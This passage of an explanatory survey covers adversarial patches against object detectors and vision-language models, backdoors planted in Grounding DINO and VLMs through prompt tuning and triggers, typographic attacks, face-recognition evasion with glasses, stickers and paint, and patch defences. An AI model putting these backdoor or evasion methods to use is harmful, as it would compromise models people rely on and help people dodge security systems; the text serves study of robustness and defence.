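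If the account is accurate, the attack worked against a commercial product, which is rare. But Cluley and TechSpot both rely on Swearingen's word, and neither gives the number of passes, the distance or the speed. They mention no run with the same car uncovered, so an empty log could mean that the camera tends to miss cars in that position. They also mention no run with the car in a plain wrap, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the paintwork.

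It is also unclear which part of the software failed. Cluley writes that the patterns leave the number plate uncovered, so a system that searches for plates directly could still read it. A system that looks for a vehicle before reading the plate could miss both. The result may therefore depend on whether the system's class list contains "vehicle", "plate" or both, and on the order in which it looks for them.

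Swearingen keeps his best patterns private so that camera makers cannot train their software on them. This may help the patterns stay effective longer, but it also prevents other researchers from checking them.

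## What changes when the class list is free text

An open-vocabulary detector can report objects that a COCO detector cannot, such as a pram, because its operator types in the words to look for. Free text changes which scores an attacker has to lower and which false labels are possible, but tests so far have not shown that it makes a detector harder to fool.

### Matching image regions with words

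Cheng, Song and colleagues (2024), in *YOLO-World*, started from YOLOv8 and replaced its class outputs with a comparison. A text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, turns each word or phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector computes an embedding of the same length for each candidate box. The score of box k for phrase j is

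s_(k,j) = α · (e_k / ‖e_k‖) · (w_j / ‖w_j‖) + β

where e_k is the embedding of the box, w_j is the embedding of the phrase, and α and β are numbers learned in training. Dividing each embedding by its length leaves only its direction, so the score is high when the two point the same way.

The same patch can mislabel an object or hide it, depending on the prompt. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with (0.6, 0.8) for a box on a pedestrian, (0.8, 0.6) for "person" and (0.8, −0.6) for "bus". Before scaling by α and β, the box scores 0.96 for "person" and 0 for "bus". If a patch changes the box's embedding to (0.8, −0.6), the "person" score falls to 0.28 and the "bus" score rises to 1. An operator who typed both words now gets a "bus" box on the pedestrian, while one who typed only "person" may get no box.

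The attacker still needs a target label that the detector can give, but the operator now chooses the labels. In practice, the detector often still uses a stored list. Cheng and colleagues encode the operator's words once, store the results as an "offline vocabulary" and remove the text encoder to save time. *YOLOE* (2025) describes a mode without prompts that takes names from a large built-in vocabulary. An operator can change a stored list without retraining the detector, so an attacker may not know what is on it.

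According to *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026), YOLO-World reduces each expression to a single embedding, so it cannot match the words in "person in a red coat" to the image one by one. A longer description therefore doesn't necessarily make the detector harder to attack.

*Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compares words and image regions at several stages. It joins all the class names into one text of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The network mixes text and image features, then compares more than 10,000 image positions with every token. It keeps the 900 positions with the highest match to any token and refines them into boxes. The dot product of each refined box's features with each token's features gives the final scores.

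An attacker could try to keep a pedestrian out of the 900 positions or lower the final score for "person". Keeping the pedestrian out looks difficult, because a street scene with few listed objects leaves many positions free. Training treats each token's score separately, so raising the score for "bus" does not automatically lower the score for "person". Closed-set detectors with sigmoid scores behave in much the same way.

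### Boxes written as text

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a written request and writes its answer one token at a time. Some VLMs can write the coordinates of a box. *IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format that scales each coordinate to a range from 0 to 1,000. If a pedestrian stands between pixels 320 and 480 of an image 640 pixels wide, the model writes 500 and 750 as the left and right edges. The box normally comes without a confidence score, so the operator has no threshold to set.

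In the study that introduced the conditional success rate, which counts only people a model still finds behind a grey patch, Liang and colleagues attacked all three kinds of model. They changed one term of the loss to suit each kind:

| Kind of model | What the attack lowers |
|---|---|
| Closed-set detector | the highest "person" score of any candidate box |
| Open-vocabulary detector | the highest similarity between any region and the "person" embedding |
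| Vision-language model | the log probability of the token that opens the person's box |

### Eleven models and eleven patches

Liang and colleagues computed one white-box patch for each of eleven models, using 1,324 training images, each showing exactly one person. They pasted the patch digitally onto the middle of the person and made its sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. Training included random rotation and brightness changes, plus the usual loss terms for printability and smoothness.

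They tested the patches on 331 validation images from the same sources and 999 street photographs from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The table gives conditional success rates in percent and model sizes in millions of parameters. Grounding DINO-Tiny and Grounding DINO-Base are two sizes of the same design.

| Model | Kind | Size | Validation images | Waymo images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | closed-set | 9.5 | 78.3 | 86.1 |
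| YOLO26s | closed-set | 9.5 | 65.3 | 38.7 |
| RT-DETRv2 | closed-set | 20.2 | 61.9 | 80.4 |
| YOLO-World | open-vocabulary | 76.2 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Grounding DINO-Tiny | open-vocabulary | 172.3 | 63.6 | 62.1 |
| Grounding DINO-Base | open-vocabulary | 232.8 | 54.9 | 40.2 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | VLM | 1,300 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | VLM | 2,100 | 57.7 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM | 2,100 | 20.1 | 39.7 |
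| PaliGemma 2-3B | VLM | 3,000 | 55.2 | 15.4 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | VLM | 3,100 | 14.3 | 5.8 |

A model with a low rate can still be a poor detector. With no patch, MiniCPM-V 4.6 found only 51.1 percent of the Waymo pedestrians, and InternVL3-2B found 27.6 percent.

Some of the photographs came from AdvT-Shirt-1K, a collection of people wearing shirts with adversarial patterns made for older detectors. The eleven models resisted these patterns but were still vulnerable to other attacks. In the 41 validation images from this collection, all six detectors found every wearer, and no VLM missed more than two. After Liang and colleagues pasted on the new patches, YOLO11s, YOLO26s and InternVL3-2B missed everyone they had found behind the grey patch.

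### No box, a box on the patch or a box elsewhere

Liang and colleagues sorted the failures into three types. In an omission, the model returns no box. In a substitution, it returns a box that overlaps the patch with an IoU of at least 0.5. In a displacement, it returns a box that matches neither the person nor the patch. The table gives the percentage of images with each type of failure, so each model's three figures add up to its conditional success rate, apart from rounding.

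| Model | Omission, validation | Substitution, validation | Displacement, validation | Omission, Waymo | Substitution, Waymo | Displacement, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| YOLO26s | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 61.2 | 0.5 | 18.7 |
| YOLO-World | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 22.4 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Grounding DINO-Tiny | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 16.6 | 36.7 |
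| Grounding DINO-Base | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 1.4 | 18.0 | 20.9 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 9.3 |
| InternVL3-2B | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 38.8 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 4.7 |

The pattern on the validation images largely follows the output format. A closed-set detector drops a box when its score falls below the threshold. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B start each box with a special token, and if the patch makes that token unlikely enough, no box follows. The other three VLMs write coordinates as ordinary text and produce a box whether or not they can locate the person, so the attack can only move the box.

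This may also explain why these three models had the lowest rates among the VLMs. The attack was designed to suppress a box, and these models have no single token that controls whether a box appears. An attack designed to move the box might do better, but Liang and colleagues did not try one. The existing patches do shift boxes slightly. Raising the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9 increased Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate from 20.1 to 95.6 percent, still with no omissions.

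Output format explains less on the Waymo images. InternVL3-2B and both versions of Grounding DINO mostly returned misplaced boxes there rather than no boxes, while the closed-set detectors still mainly missed objects.

Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous than missing ones, because later software can detect a missing box but cannot distinguish a wrong box from a right one. If a pedestrian's box is 100 by 200 pixels and the patch inside it is 50 by 50, a box drawn tightly around the patch has an IoU of 0.125 with the pedestrian's box. A car that estimates distance from box height would place the pedestrian about four times as far away as they really are.

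Software often can't tell an omission from a correct result, because an empty street also produces no box. A camera that alerts a guard to any "person" box would still raise an alert after a substitution or a displacement. None of the patches would have prevented that alert if the camera used Qwen3-VL-2B or LFM2.5-VL-3B. But such a camera might raise many false alarms if the model also writes a box when nobody is there.

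### Does free text make a detector safer?

YOLO-World offers the best evidence that a free-text class list makes a difference. Its conditional rate was 18.2 percent on the validation images, compared with 78.3 percent for YOLO11s. But it has eight times as many parameters as YOLO11s, and Cheng and colleagues trained it on about 1.6 million images, many times more than are in COCO's training set. Either difference could account for the gap. Grounding DINO-Tiny also takes text prompts and is larger than YOLO-World, yet its rate was 63.6 percent, higher than RT-DETRv2's.

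The ranges overlap for VLMs too. The six detectors had rates from 18.2 to 78.3 percent, and the five VLMs had rates from 9.2 to 57.7 percent. Isolating the effect of free text would require comparing two versions of one detector trained on the same images, one with a class list and the other with text prompts.

The ranking also depends on the score threshold. Liang and colleagues used the conventional thresholds of 0.5 for closed-set detectors and 0.3 for open-vocabulary ones. The next table gives conditional rates in percent on the validation images at other thresholds.

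| Detector | Threshold 0.1 | Usual threshold | Highest threshold tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2 | 78.3 | 83.8 (at 0.7) |
| YOLO26s | 40.7 | 65.3 | 67.9 (at 0.7) |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7 | 61.9 | 68.6 (at 0.7) |
| YOLO-World | 11.1 | 18.2 | 23.1 (at 0.4) |
| Grounding DINO-Tiny | 4.5 | 63.6 | 81.2 (at 0.4) |
| Grounding DINO-Base | 3.6 | 54.9 | 77.4 (at 0.4) |

At a score threshold of 0.1, all three open-vocabulary detectors did better than any closed-set one. The patch evidently left most people with a Grounding DINO score between 0.1 and 0.3. But a score of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in different detector designs. A lower threshold also lets through more false boxes, which the study did not count.

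Liang and colleagues prompted every model only with "person", so their tests cannot show what happens to false labels. Nor can they show competition between labels, which can help an attacker against a softmax detector. A test with "person", "bus" and "dog" in the same prompt would show whether a patch can change one label into another, and whether adding words to the prompt makes a person easier or harder to hide.

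Attacks computed on closed-set detectors can also affect text-prompted ones, as the R-PGA car camouflage did with GLIP, another open-vocabulary detector.

Earlier work on ordinary changes to images does not settle the question either. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on COCO-O, which shows COCO's classes in bad weather and as paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handmade objects. It also tested them on COCO photographs with backgrounds altered to mislead detectors. The table gives mAP in percent, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

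| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Original backgrounds | Misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT | 26.4 | 16.0 | 42.5 | 22.8 |
| YOLO-World | 39.3 | 23.4 | 49.8 | 24.6 |
| Grounding DINO | 48.4 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 34.7 |

All three models lost accuracy, even though Chhipa and colleagues made the task easier by naming only objects that were present in each image. Grounding DINO lost the least, and YOLO-World lost about half its mAP on the misleading backgrounds. At the usual thresholds, YOLO-World resisted the patches by Liang and colleagues far better than Grounding DINO did. The two studies may have used different versions of these models, but resistance to unusual images seems to be a poor predictor of resistance to patches.

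### How the wording of a request changes the result

Free text also lets the operator ask for the same thing in different words. Liang and colleagues kept each VLM's patch fixed and reworded the request. With PaliGemma 2-3B, the patch had a conditional success rate of 55.2 percent for "detect all people", the request used in training, but 39.2 percent for "detect all persons". With LFM2.5-VL-3B, rewording the request lowered the rate from 14.3 percent to between 1.3 and 2.3 percent.

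Rewording helped the attacker against MiniCPM-V 4.6. Its rate of 9.2 percent, the lowest of all eleven models, was for a request beginning "Locate the person". When the request began with "Identify the person", the rate was 42.7 percent, even though the attack was not trained on that wording. The requests also differed in their instructions about the answer's format, so the verb may not be the cause. Qwen3-VL-2B stayed between 17.1 and 20.1 percent across all four wordings.

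An attacker who doesn't know how the class list is worded can't predict exactly how well a patch will work. The operator also can't rely on rewording the list to weaken the patch. One test per model is too few to rank vision-language models by robustness.

### Backdoors planted through prompts

Someone who adapts a detector for a customer can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular visual trigger. Closed-set detectors can have backdoors too, but in text-prompted detectors an attacker can also plant one with little computation through prompt tuning. Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra vectors that the network processes along with the words or the image.

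Raj and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, planted a backdoor in Grounding DINO this way. They trained extra vectors on both the text and image sides, together with a small square trigger. The total loss was

L_total = L_clean + λ · L_poisoned

The first term rewards correct boxes on normal images. The second rewards the attacker's chosen output on images with the trigger, and λ sets its weight. For the first ten rounds of training, the trigger was a fifth as wide and high as the object's box. For the last five, it was a tenth as wide and high, so it covered 1 percent of the box's area.

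On six small datasets, the trigger made the detector assign the attacker's label to 75 to 100 percent of the marked objects. On normal images, the tuned detector was more accurate than the original. On a vehicle dataset, for example, its mAP rose from 61.5 to 64.9 percent, so a customer who tested it would see an improvement.

The text vectors contributed less to the backdoor than the image vectors did. On the vehicle images, tuning only the text vectors gave a success rate of 8 percent, tuning only the image vectors gave 64 percent, and tuning both gave 79 percent. The trigger is in the image, so the image vectors more directly influence how the network processes it.

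The attack depends on the exact class name. When Raj and Arora changed "Bus" to "A Bus" in the prompt, the success rate fell from 79 to 4 percent, but "Buses" lowered it only to 71 percent. Even with "A Bus", the trigger cut mAP from 62.9 to 29.4 percent, so rewording prevented most false "bus" labels but did not restore normal detection. Raj and Arora suspect that training on several versions of the name would make the backdoor less sensitive to wording.

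Raj and Arora also trained triggers to make objects disappear. Nearly every method reached a success rate of 100 percent. This included text-only tuning, even though the target class's average precision (AP) on the vehicle images was 78.6 percent with or without the trigger. They therefore judged these attacks by the drop in AP, and counted an attack as successful if AP fell by at least half. Tuning both the text and image sides achieved this on five of the six datasets.

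An attacker who plants a backdoor in a VLM can describe the target in free text instead of choosing it from a class list. Li and colleagues trained a second network that takes an image and a description of any object in it, then adds a faint pattern to the image. A VLM with the matching backdoor draws its box around the described object, whatever the user requests. In one example, a user asks for the French fries and the model boxes the hamburger. Success rates ranged from 25.7 to 68.1 percent across three VLMs and five datasets. The attacker must get the victim to use the altered model, for example by publishing it for download.

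### Words written in the scene

Models trained on images with captions can confuse an object with a word written on it. A typographic attack exploits this confusion. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a test set of 171 photographs of everyday objects with misleading words on sticky notes. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) chose the words by the similarity between text and image, which raised the attack's success against CLIP by 21 percent compared with random choices.

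The weakness also affects newer models. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) reports that misleading words cut VLMs' classification performance by up to 33 percent. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 on telling real images from AI-generated ones. False labels and written instructions misled the models more often than random text did, so the meaning of the words mattered as well as the area they covered.

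None of these tests required a model to draw a box, so they don't show whether printing "tree" on a shirt would make its wearer harder for an open-vocabulary detector to find. The shirt might not fool YOLO-World, which uses CLIP's text encoder for the operator's words but a YOLO backbone for the image. YOLO-World therefore does not directly inherit the part of CLIP that responds to words in pictures, though training on captioned images could still teach it a similar response.

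Li and colleagues tested whether written words could steer the boxes drawn by two VLMs that had no backdoor. They wrote "Here is the grounding target" in small letters on the object they wanted the model to box. This worked in only 0.7 to 8.5 percent of cases. Optimised patterns may exploit the same weakness more effectively. The patches that Liang and colleagues computed for VLMs contain shapes that resemble text, while those for detectors consist of fine patterns. But nobody has tested whether the letter-like shapes cause the model to miss the person.

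## Why fooling a detector is not fooling face recognition

A shirt that removes the "person" box from a detector's output doesn't change the wearer's face. Face recognition software finds the face, crops it from the image and compares it with stored faces, so a pattern on the chest doesn't normally reach the network that identifies people.

### From a camera frame to a name

Suppose a camera at an office door recognises 200 employees. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) describe the stages of such a system in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*. A face detector first draws a box around each face. An alignment step then locates points such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the face to put those points in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of the well-known model FaceNet from 98.87 to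 99.63 percent, which removed about two thirds of its errors.

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, a method that many later attacks target, align each face by five points and crop it to 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network turns the crop into an embedding of 512 numbers. The software compares this embedding, a, with a stored one, b, by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

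The similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software accepts a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A phone makes a one-to-one comparison, because it only has to check whether the face belongs to its owner. A camera system used to identify people compares the face with everyone in its gallery, the set of enrolled people, and takes the closest match above the threshold.

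Face recognition uses a class list during training. One training set that Deng and colleagues used contains 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, and the network learns to classify them, with each person as a class. To make the task harder, they add 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between a face's embedding and the centre of its own class before computing the softmax. To compensate, the network has to bring the embeddings of the same person's photographs closer together.

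After training, Deng and colleagues discard the layer that holds the 85,000 classes and keep only the part that computes embeddings. To enrol a new employee, the operator runs one photograph through the network and stores the resulting embedding of 512 numbers. This requires no retraining, whereas a COCO detector would have to be retrained to add the class "pram". *LVFace* (2025) calls this the open-set case, in which none of the people the system must recognise appeared in its training data.

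### Dodging and impersonation

In a dodging attack, someone tries not to be recognised as themselves, while in an impersonation attack they try to be recognised as a particular other person. A simple example of both uses embeddings with only two numbers and a threshold of 0.5. Anna's stored embedding is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1). Anna stands in front of the camera, with or without a computed pattern on her face.

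| Anna's face | Embedding | Similarity to Anna | Similarity to Ben | Result of a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | Anna |
| Dodging pattern | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.28 | −0.96 | nobody |
| Impersonation pattern | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | Ben |
| Weaker impersonation pattern | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | Ben |

The weaker pattern fools a search, which returns Ben because he is the closer match. But it would not stop Anna's phone from unlocking, because her similarity to her own stored face is still above 0.5.

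An attacker dodges recognition by minimising the similarity to their own stored embedding, and impersonates Ben by maximising the similarity to his. They can compute both attacks from photographs if they have the model or a good substitute, and they don't need to know who else is in the gallery. Ben still has to be enrolled for the impersonation to work, just as a false label has to be on a detector's class list.

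The errors also have different consequences. If a detector misses a person, the software has no box to work with. If the software detects a face but fails to match it, it still has a picture of the face, which an operator could save and compare later with a different model. A guard would see that a "giraffe" label on a pedestrian is absurd, but a wrong name looks plausible and may get someone into trouble.

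A larger gallery makes false matches more likely. If the similarity between two strangers' faces exceeds the threshold once in 100,000 comparisons, a search among 200 employees produces a false match about 0.2 percent of the time. A search among a million people would produce about ten false matches per search. The operator of a large gallery therefore needs a stricter threshold, which makes dodging easier because the attacker doesn't have to lower the similarity as far.

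### Makeup that blocks the face finder

The first stage of face recognition is an object detector with a single class, "face". *YOLO5Face* (2021) treats face detection as object detection and builds its detector from YOLOv5. At this stage, an attacker can try to hide a face or create a false one, but cannot get a face labelled as something else because there is no other class.

The artist Adam Harvey attacked this stage in 2010 with *CV Dazzle*, which describes makeup and hairstyles designed to defeat the Viola-Jones face detector, then in wide use. Viola-Jones puts each part of an image through about 20 to 25 tests for patterns of light and dark, such as dark eyes beside a lighter nose bridge. A face has to pass every test to be detected, so an attacker only has to make it fail one. Harvey's designs put light colours where the tests require dark ones and vice versa, and partly cover the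 nose bridge or an eye.

Four of Harvey's first five looks blocked all four versions of the detector that he tried, and the other blocked three. He tested them on still photographs with the pose and lighting of a passport picture. If the software finds no face, it has nothing to align or match, so these looks also blocked recognition. But Harvey has advised against using them since 2016, because security systems have replaced Viola-Jones with neural networks. He also complains that journalists often describe the designs as attacks on face recognition, which is a separate algorithm with different weaknesses.

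Attackers can also make a face detector report faces that don't exist. McCoyd and Wagner (2016), in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, produced images that Viola-Jones detects as faces although no person would. It still detected some of them after they were printed and photographed. Harvey's later HyperFace project put many such false faces on a textile. Harvey says the pattern is a decoy and does not make its wearer invisible to face recognition. The real face is still in the image, and the detector can return it along with the false ones.

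### Printed glasses

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked the stage that identifies the face. They printed patterns on paper for about 22 cents and stuck them to the front of ordinary glasses frames, which covered about 6 percent of the aligned face image. They computed each pattern from 30 to 50 photographs of the wearer, with the same kinds of smoothness and printability terms later used to compute patches against detectors.

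Unlike most current systems, the networks they attacked had a fixed list of people. One recognised 10 people and another 143, and both used softmax to choose among them. Three of the researchers wore the glasses indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera and with only slight changes of pose. Their success rates, in percent of photographs, varied widely for impersonation:

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
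|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100 | 87.9 | 48.5 |
| 10 people | B | 97.2 | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| 10 people | C | 80.0 | 16.1 | 0 |
| 143 people | A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 143 people | B | 100 | 16.2 | 0 |
| 143 people | C | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each wearer tried to impersonate a different, randomly chosen person on each network, so the table doesn't show whether a longer list makes impersonation harder. A digital test provides weak evidence that it does. Impersonation with glasses succeeded in 91.7 percent of attempts on a third network, which recognised 2,622 celebrities, and in 100 percent on the two smaller networks. Sharif and colleagues suggest that on the larger network, other people's classes may lie between the attacker's and the target's.

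Wearer C could not dodge the 10-person network at all with the standard frames. He was the only one of the three researchers who wore glasses in that network's training photographs, so the network may have learned to associate glasses with him. His success rate reached 80 percent only with larger frames that covered 10 percent of the image.

Sharif and colleagues also tried to evade Viola-Jones, but only by editing photographs. They made 19 of 20 faces undetectable by attacking just the first of the detector's tests, but the changes were often noticeable. After they added accessories such as a wig, a winter hat and bright contact lenses, all 20 faces escaped detection with much smaller pixel changes. This attack needed a different loss from the glasses attack because it had to lower the score for "face" instead of the probability of a particular person.

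### A sticker on a hat

Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, attacked an open-set system by putting a rectangular paper sticker on a hat. They computed it on an ArcFace model by minimising

L = cos(e_x, e_a) + λ · TV

where e_x is the embedding of the face with the sticker, e_a is the embedding of an ordinary photograph of the same person, and TV is the usual penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels. During training, they bent the simulated sticker as a hat would and varied its position slightly.

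They printed a separate sticker for each of ten people and photographed them from the front in even light. Eight of the stickers lowered the wearer's similarity to their own ordinary photograph by more than 0.5, compared with wearing the same hat without the sticker. The other two wearers were children under 10, whose similarity was lower to begin with. With the sticker on, only one of the ten still had a similarity above 0.2.

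Komkov and Petiushko gave no success rate, because the result depends on the operator's threshold. In one ArcFace benchmark, the threshold ranged from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches the operator would accept. At least nine of the ten people scored below 0.328, so the sticker would have hidden their identities at any threshold in that range.

They also compared the faces with 1,000 strangers from a public dataset. The most similar stranger nearly always scored higher than the wearer's own photograph. But the system names a stranger only if the similarity also exceeds the threshold, so a higher score alone doesn't amount to impersonation.

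The sticker's position mattered. When Komkov and Petiushko let the program move the sticker during training, the sticker always moved down towards the eyes, and in the physical tests people pulled their hats down as far as they could. In further tests with four people, the sticker became less effective as the wearer leaned back and less of it faced the camera. The sticker also lowered similarity on other face recognition models, but by less than on the model used to compute the sticker.

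### Painted faces in 2026

The glasses and stickers were made for particular people. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a single pattern that anyone could paint on their face. They limited the search to stripes and chevrons, which are easy to copy by hand, and adjusted only the colours, angle and width. Their program laid each pattern over public photographs of faces and used gradients to reduce the similarity between photographs of the same person.

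They tested the patterns on ten recognition models. Seven were convolutional networks, including two that other researchers had trained on synthetic faces, and three were transformers. They then painted patterns on the faces of 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, in five poses and at two distances. Painting one pattern usually took 5 to 10 minutes.

The table shows how accurately, in percent, six of the ten models recognised photographs as showing the same person, along with the average for all ten. The chevrons could be any colour, but the stripes were limited to a restricted set.

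| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Chevrons | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5 | 90.8 | 48.7 | 62.3 |
| IResNet18 | 100 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| IResNet50 | 99.4 | 95.7 | 80.1 | 82.9 |
| IResNet100 | 100 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| TransFace (transformer) | 100 | 97.1 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| EdgeFace (transformer) | 100 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.9 |
| Average of all ten | 99.5 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |

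The chevrons lowered average accuracy by about 19 points, and a random pattern accounted for almost 5 of those. The paint worked best on FaceNet, an old design, while all three transformers stayed above 90 percent accuracy. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe the larger IResNet models as more resistant, but the smallest of the three IResNets in the table was the hardest to fool.

The paint had looked far more effective in simulation. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to add the same chevrons to photographs realistically, average accuracy was 26.2 percent, compared with 80.2 percent on real faces. They attribute the gap partly to the easy conditions of the physical test, which used sharp photographs in consistent light and model thresholds set for these volunteers on the same day. The paint clearly lowered similarity, but often not enough to bring it below the threshold.

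Several volunteers also said that they could not unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing an adversarial pattern. This is only an anecdote, because Borsukiewicz and colleagues don't say how many people tried or whether the random pattern had the same effect. They suspect that phones use a strict threshold because accepting a stranger would be a serious error. They expect the paint to work better in searches of very large galleries, where people are harder to tell apart, but did not test this. They also acknowledge that covering the face is usually simpler and gives stronger anonymity.

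Other recent attacks alter the face or the light coming from it. *Face De-Identification* (2026) lists patterned masks, stickers and medical bandages among the attacks that followed the printed glasses. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) computes a patch on three open models, because an attacker can't get gradients from a real camera and can make only a few queries. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses a theatre illusion called Pepper's ghost to reflect another person's features into the space between the face and the camera. It reports a high success rate on five open-source models.

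### Knitwear tested on YOLO

The Italian fashion company Cap_able sells knitted clothes with colourful computer-generated patterns. According to Dezeen's *Cap_able blocks facial recognition software with knitted clothing*, the company designed the patterns to deceive facial recognition software but tested them on the object detector YOLO. Cap_able says that YOLO does not recognise the wearers as people and instead finds dogs, zebras or giraffes in the fabric.

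The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe* gives a success rate of around 60 percent with YOLO, citing the company's founder, Rachele Didero. The article describes success as YOLO identifying, for example, a giraffe but not a human face. This description is probably mistaken, because the COCO classes include dogs, zebras and giraffes but not faces. A YOLO model with COCO's list would not report a face even if the wearer had on a plain jumper. The 60 percent most likely refers to how often YOLO failed to produce a "person" box.

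Neither article gives the distance, the score threshold or the number of people and images used to get that figure, and neither mentions a test with ordinary knitwear. An animal label doesn't always replace the "person" label, since some detectors can return both. The figure is therefore weak evidence even about YOLO, and it doesn't show whether the clothes affect face recognition.

The face recognition company NtechLab ran its own software on Cap_able's demonstration video and told Biometric Update that it had detected all the faces (*Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*). NtechLab also supplied videos that show its software recognising people in the clothes. The company has an interest in this result, and the article gives no number of faces or identification rate. But the claim is easy to believe, because the clothes leave the face uncovered and the patterns lie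 outside the aligned crop.

The main obstacle to fooling face recognition with a jumper is that the jumper leaves the pixels of the face unchanged, even if it fools every version of YOLO. NtechLab's spokesman, Alexander Tomas, explained another obstacle: recognition algorithms work differently from one another, so it is difficult for clothes to evade several at once.

### When a shirt can still matter

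Clothing can prevent face recognition if the software looks for people first and searches for faces only inside the "person" boxes. Frigate, a program for security cameras, must detect a person before it can detect a face, according to a May 2025 change to its documentation, *Face Recognition* (2025). If a shirt removes the "person" box, such a system may never search for a face. The same condition applies to Weckert's shirt and the noRecognition patterns, whose reported tests also focus on detecting people or objects.

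| Order of the software | "Person" box disappears | "Person" box remains |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the whole image for faces | can still identify the wearer | can identify the wearer |
| Searches only "person" boxes for faces | cannot identify the wearer in that frame | can identify the wearer |

To prevent identification, the shirt has to work in every frame that shows the face clearly. Suppose a camera records the wearer for three seconds at ten frames per second, and the shirt removes the "person" box in 60 percent of the 30 frames. The face stage still receives 12 frames, and one clear view of the face could be enough to identify the wearer.

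Success rates for adversarial clothing may also be misleading about face recognition, because many studies count the wearer as hidden even if the detector still draws a small box around the head and shoulders. That box contains the part of the image that face recognition needs. A small box around the legs would be counted the same way, even though it leaves out the face.

Conversely, an attack on the matching stage does not stop a detector from finding a person. Glasses or face paint might keep a system from identifying the wearer, but a camera that alerts a guard whenever it detects a person would still do so.

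## Defences and how far they hold

Operators can defend a detector by erasing suspicious parts of the image, training the detector on attacked images or checking its output for contradictions. Many of these defences stop patches that attackers didn't design to evade them. An adaptive attack is a harder test, in which the attacker knows the defence and computes a new patch to get past both it and the detector.

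JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, can restore much of a detector's accuracy against an adversarial patch, but it can be far less effective when the attacker accounts for it. In *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), a patch of 100 by 100 pixels in each of 1,000 COCO photographs cut a Faster R-CNN's mAP from 49.0 to 14.4 percent. Compressing the attacked photographs before detection brought it back up to 37.2 percent. Compression rounds numbers, so it gives an attacker no useful gradient. Liu and colleagues therefore made new patches by computing the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. Against these patches, the detector's mAP with compression was only 18.0 percent.

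### Finding the patch and blacking it out

Liu and colleagues' defence, Segment and Complete (SAC), erases the patch before the image reaches the detector. A separate network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch, and SAC marks the pixels above 0.5. Liu and colleagues trained this network first on 55,000 images with ready-made patches, then on patches computed to fool it.

The network may still miss part of a patch, so a second step completes the shape. For every possible square S with sides of s pixels, the program counts the pixels where the square and the marked area M disagree. It blacks out the whole square if

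disagreements(M, S) / s² ≤ γ

Suppose the patch is 100 by 100 pixels, and the network marks 8,500 of its 10,000 pixels plus 300 outside it. The marked area differs from the patch by 1,800 pixels, or 0.18 of the patch's area. If the limit γ is 0.2, the program covers the whole patch, including the 1,500 pixels that the network missed. It also covers slightly shifted squares that pass the same test, so the black area is a little larger than the patch.

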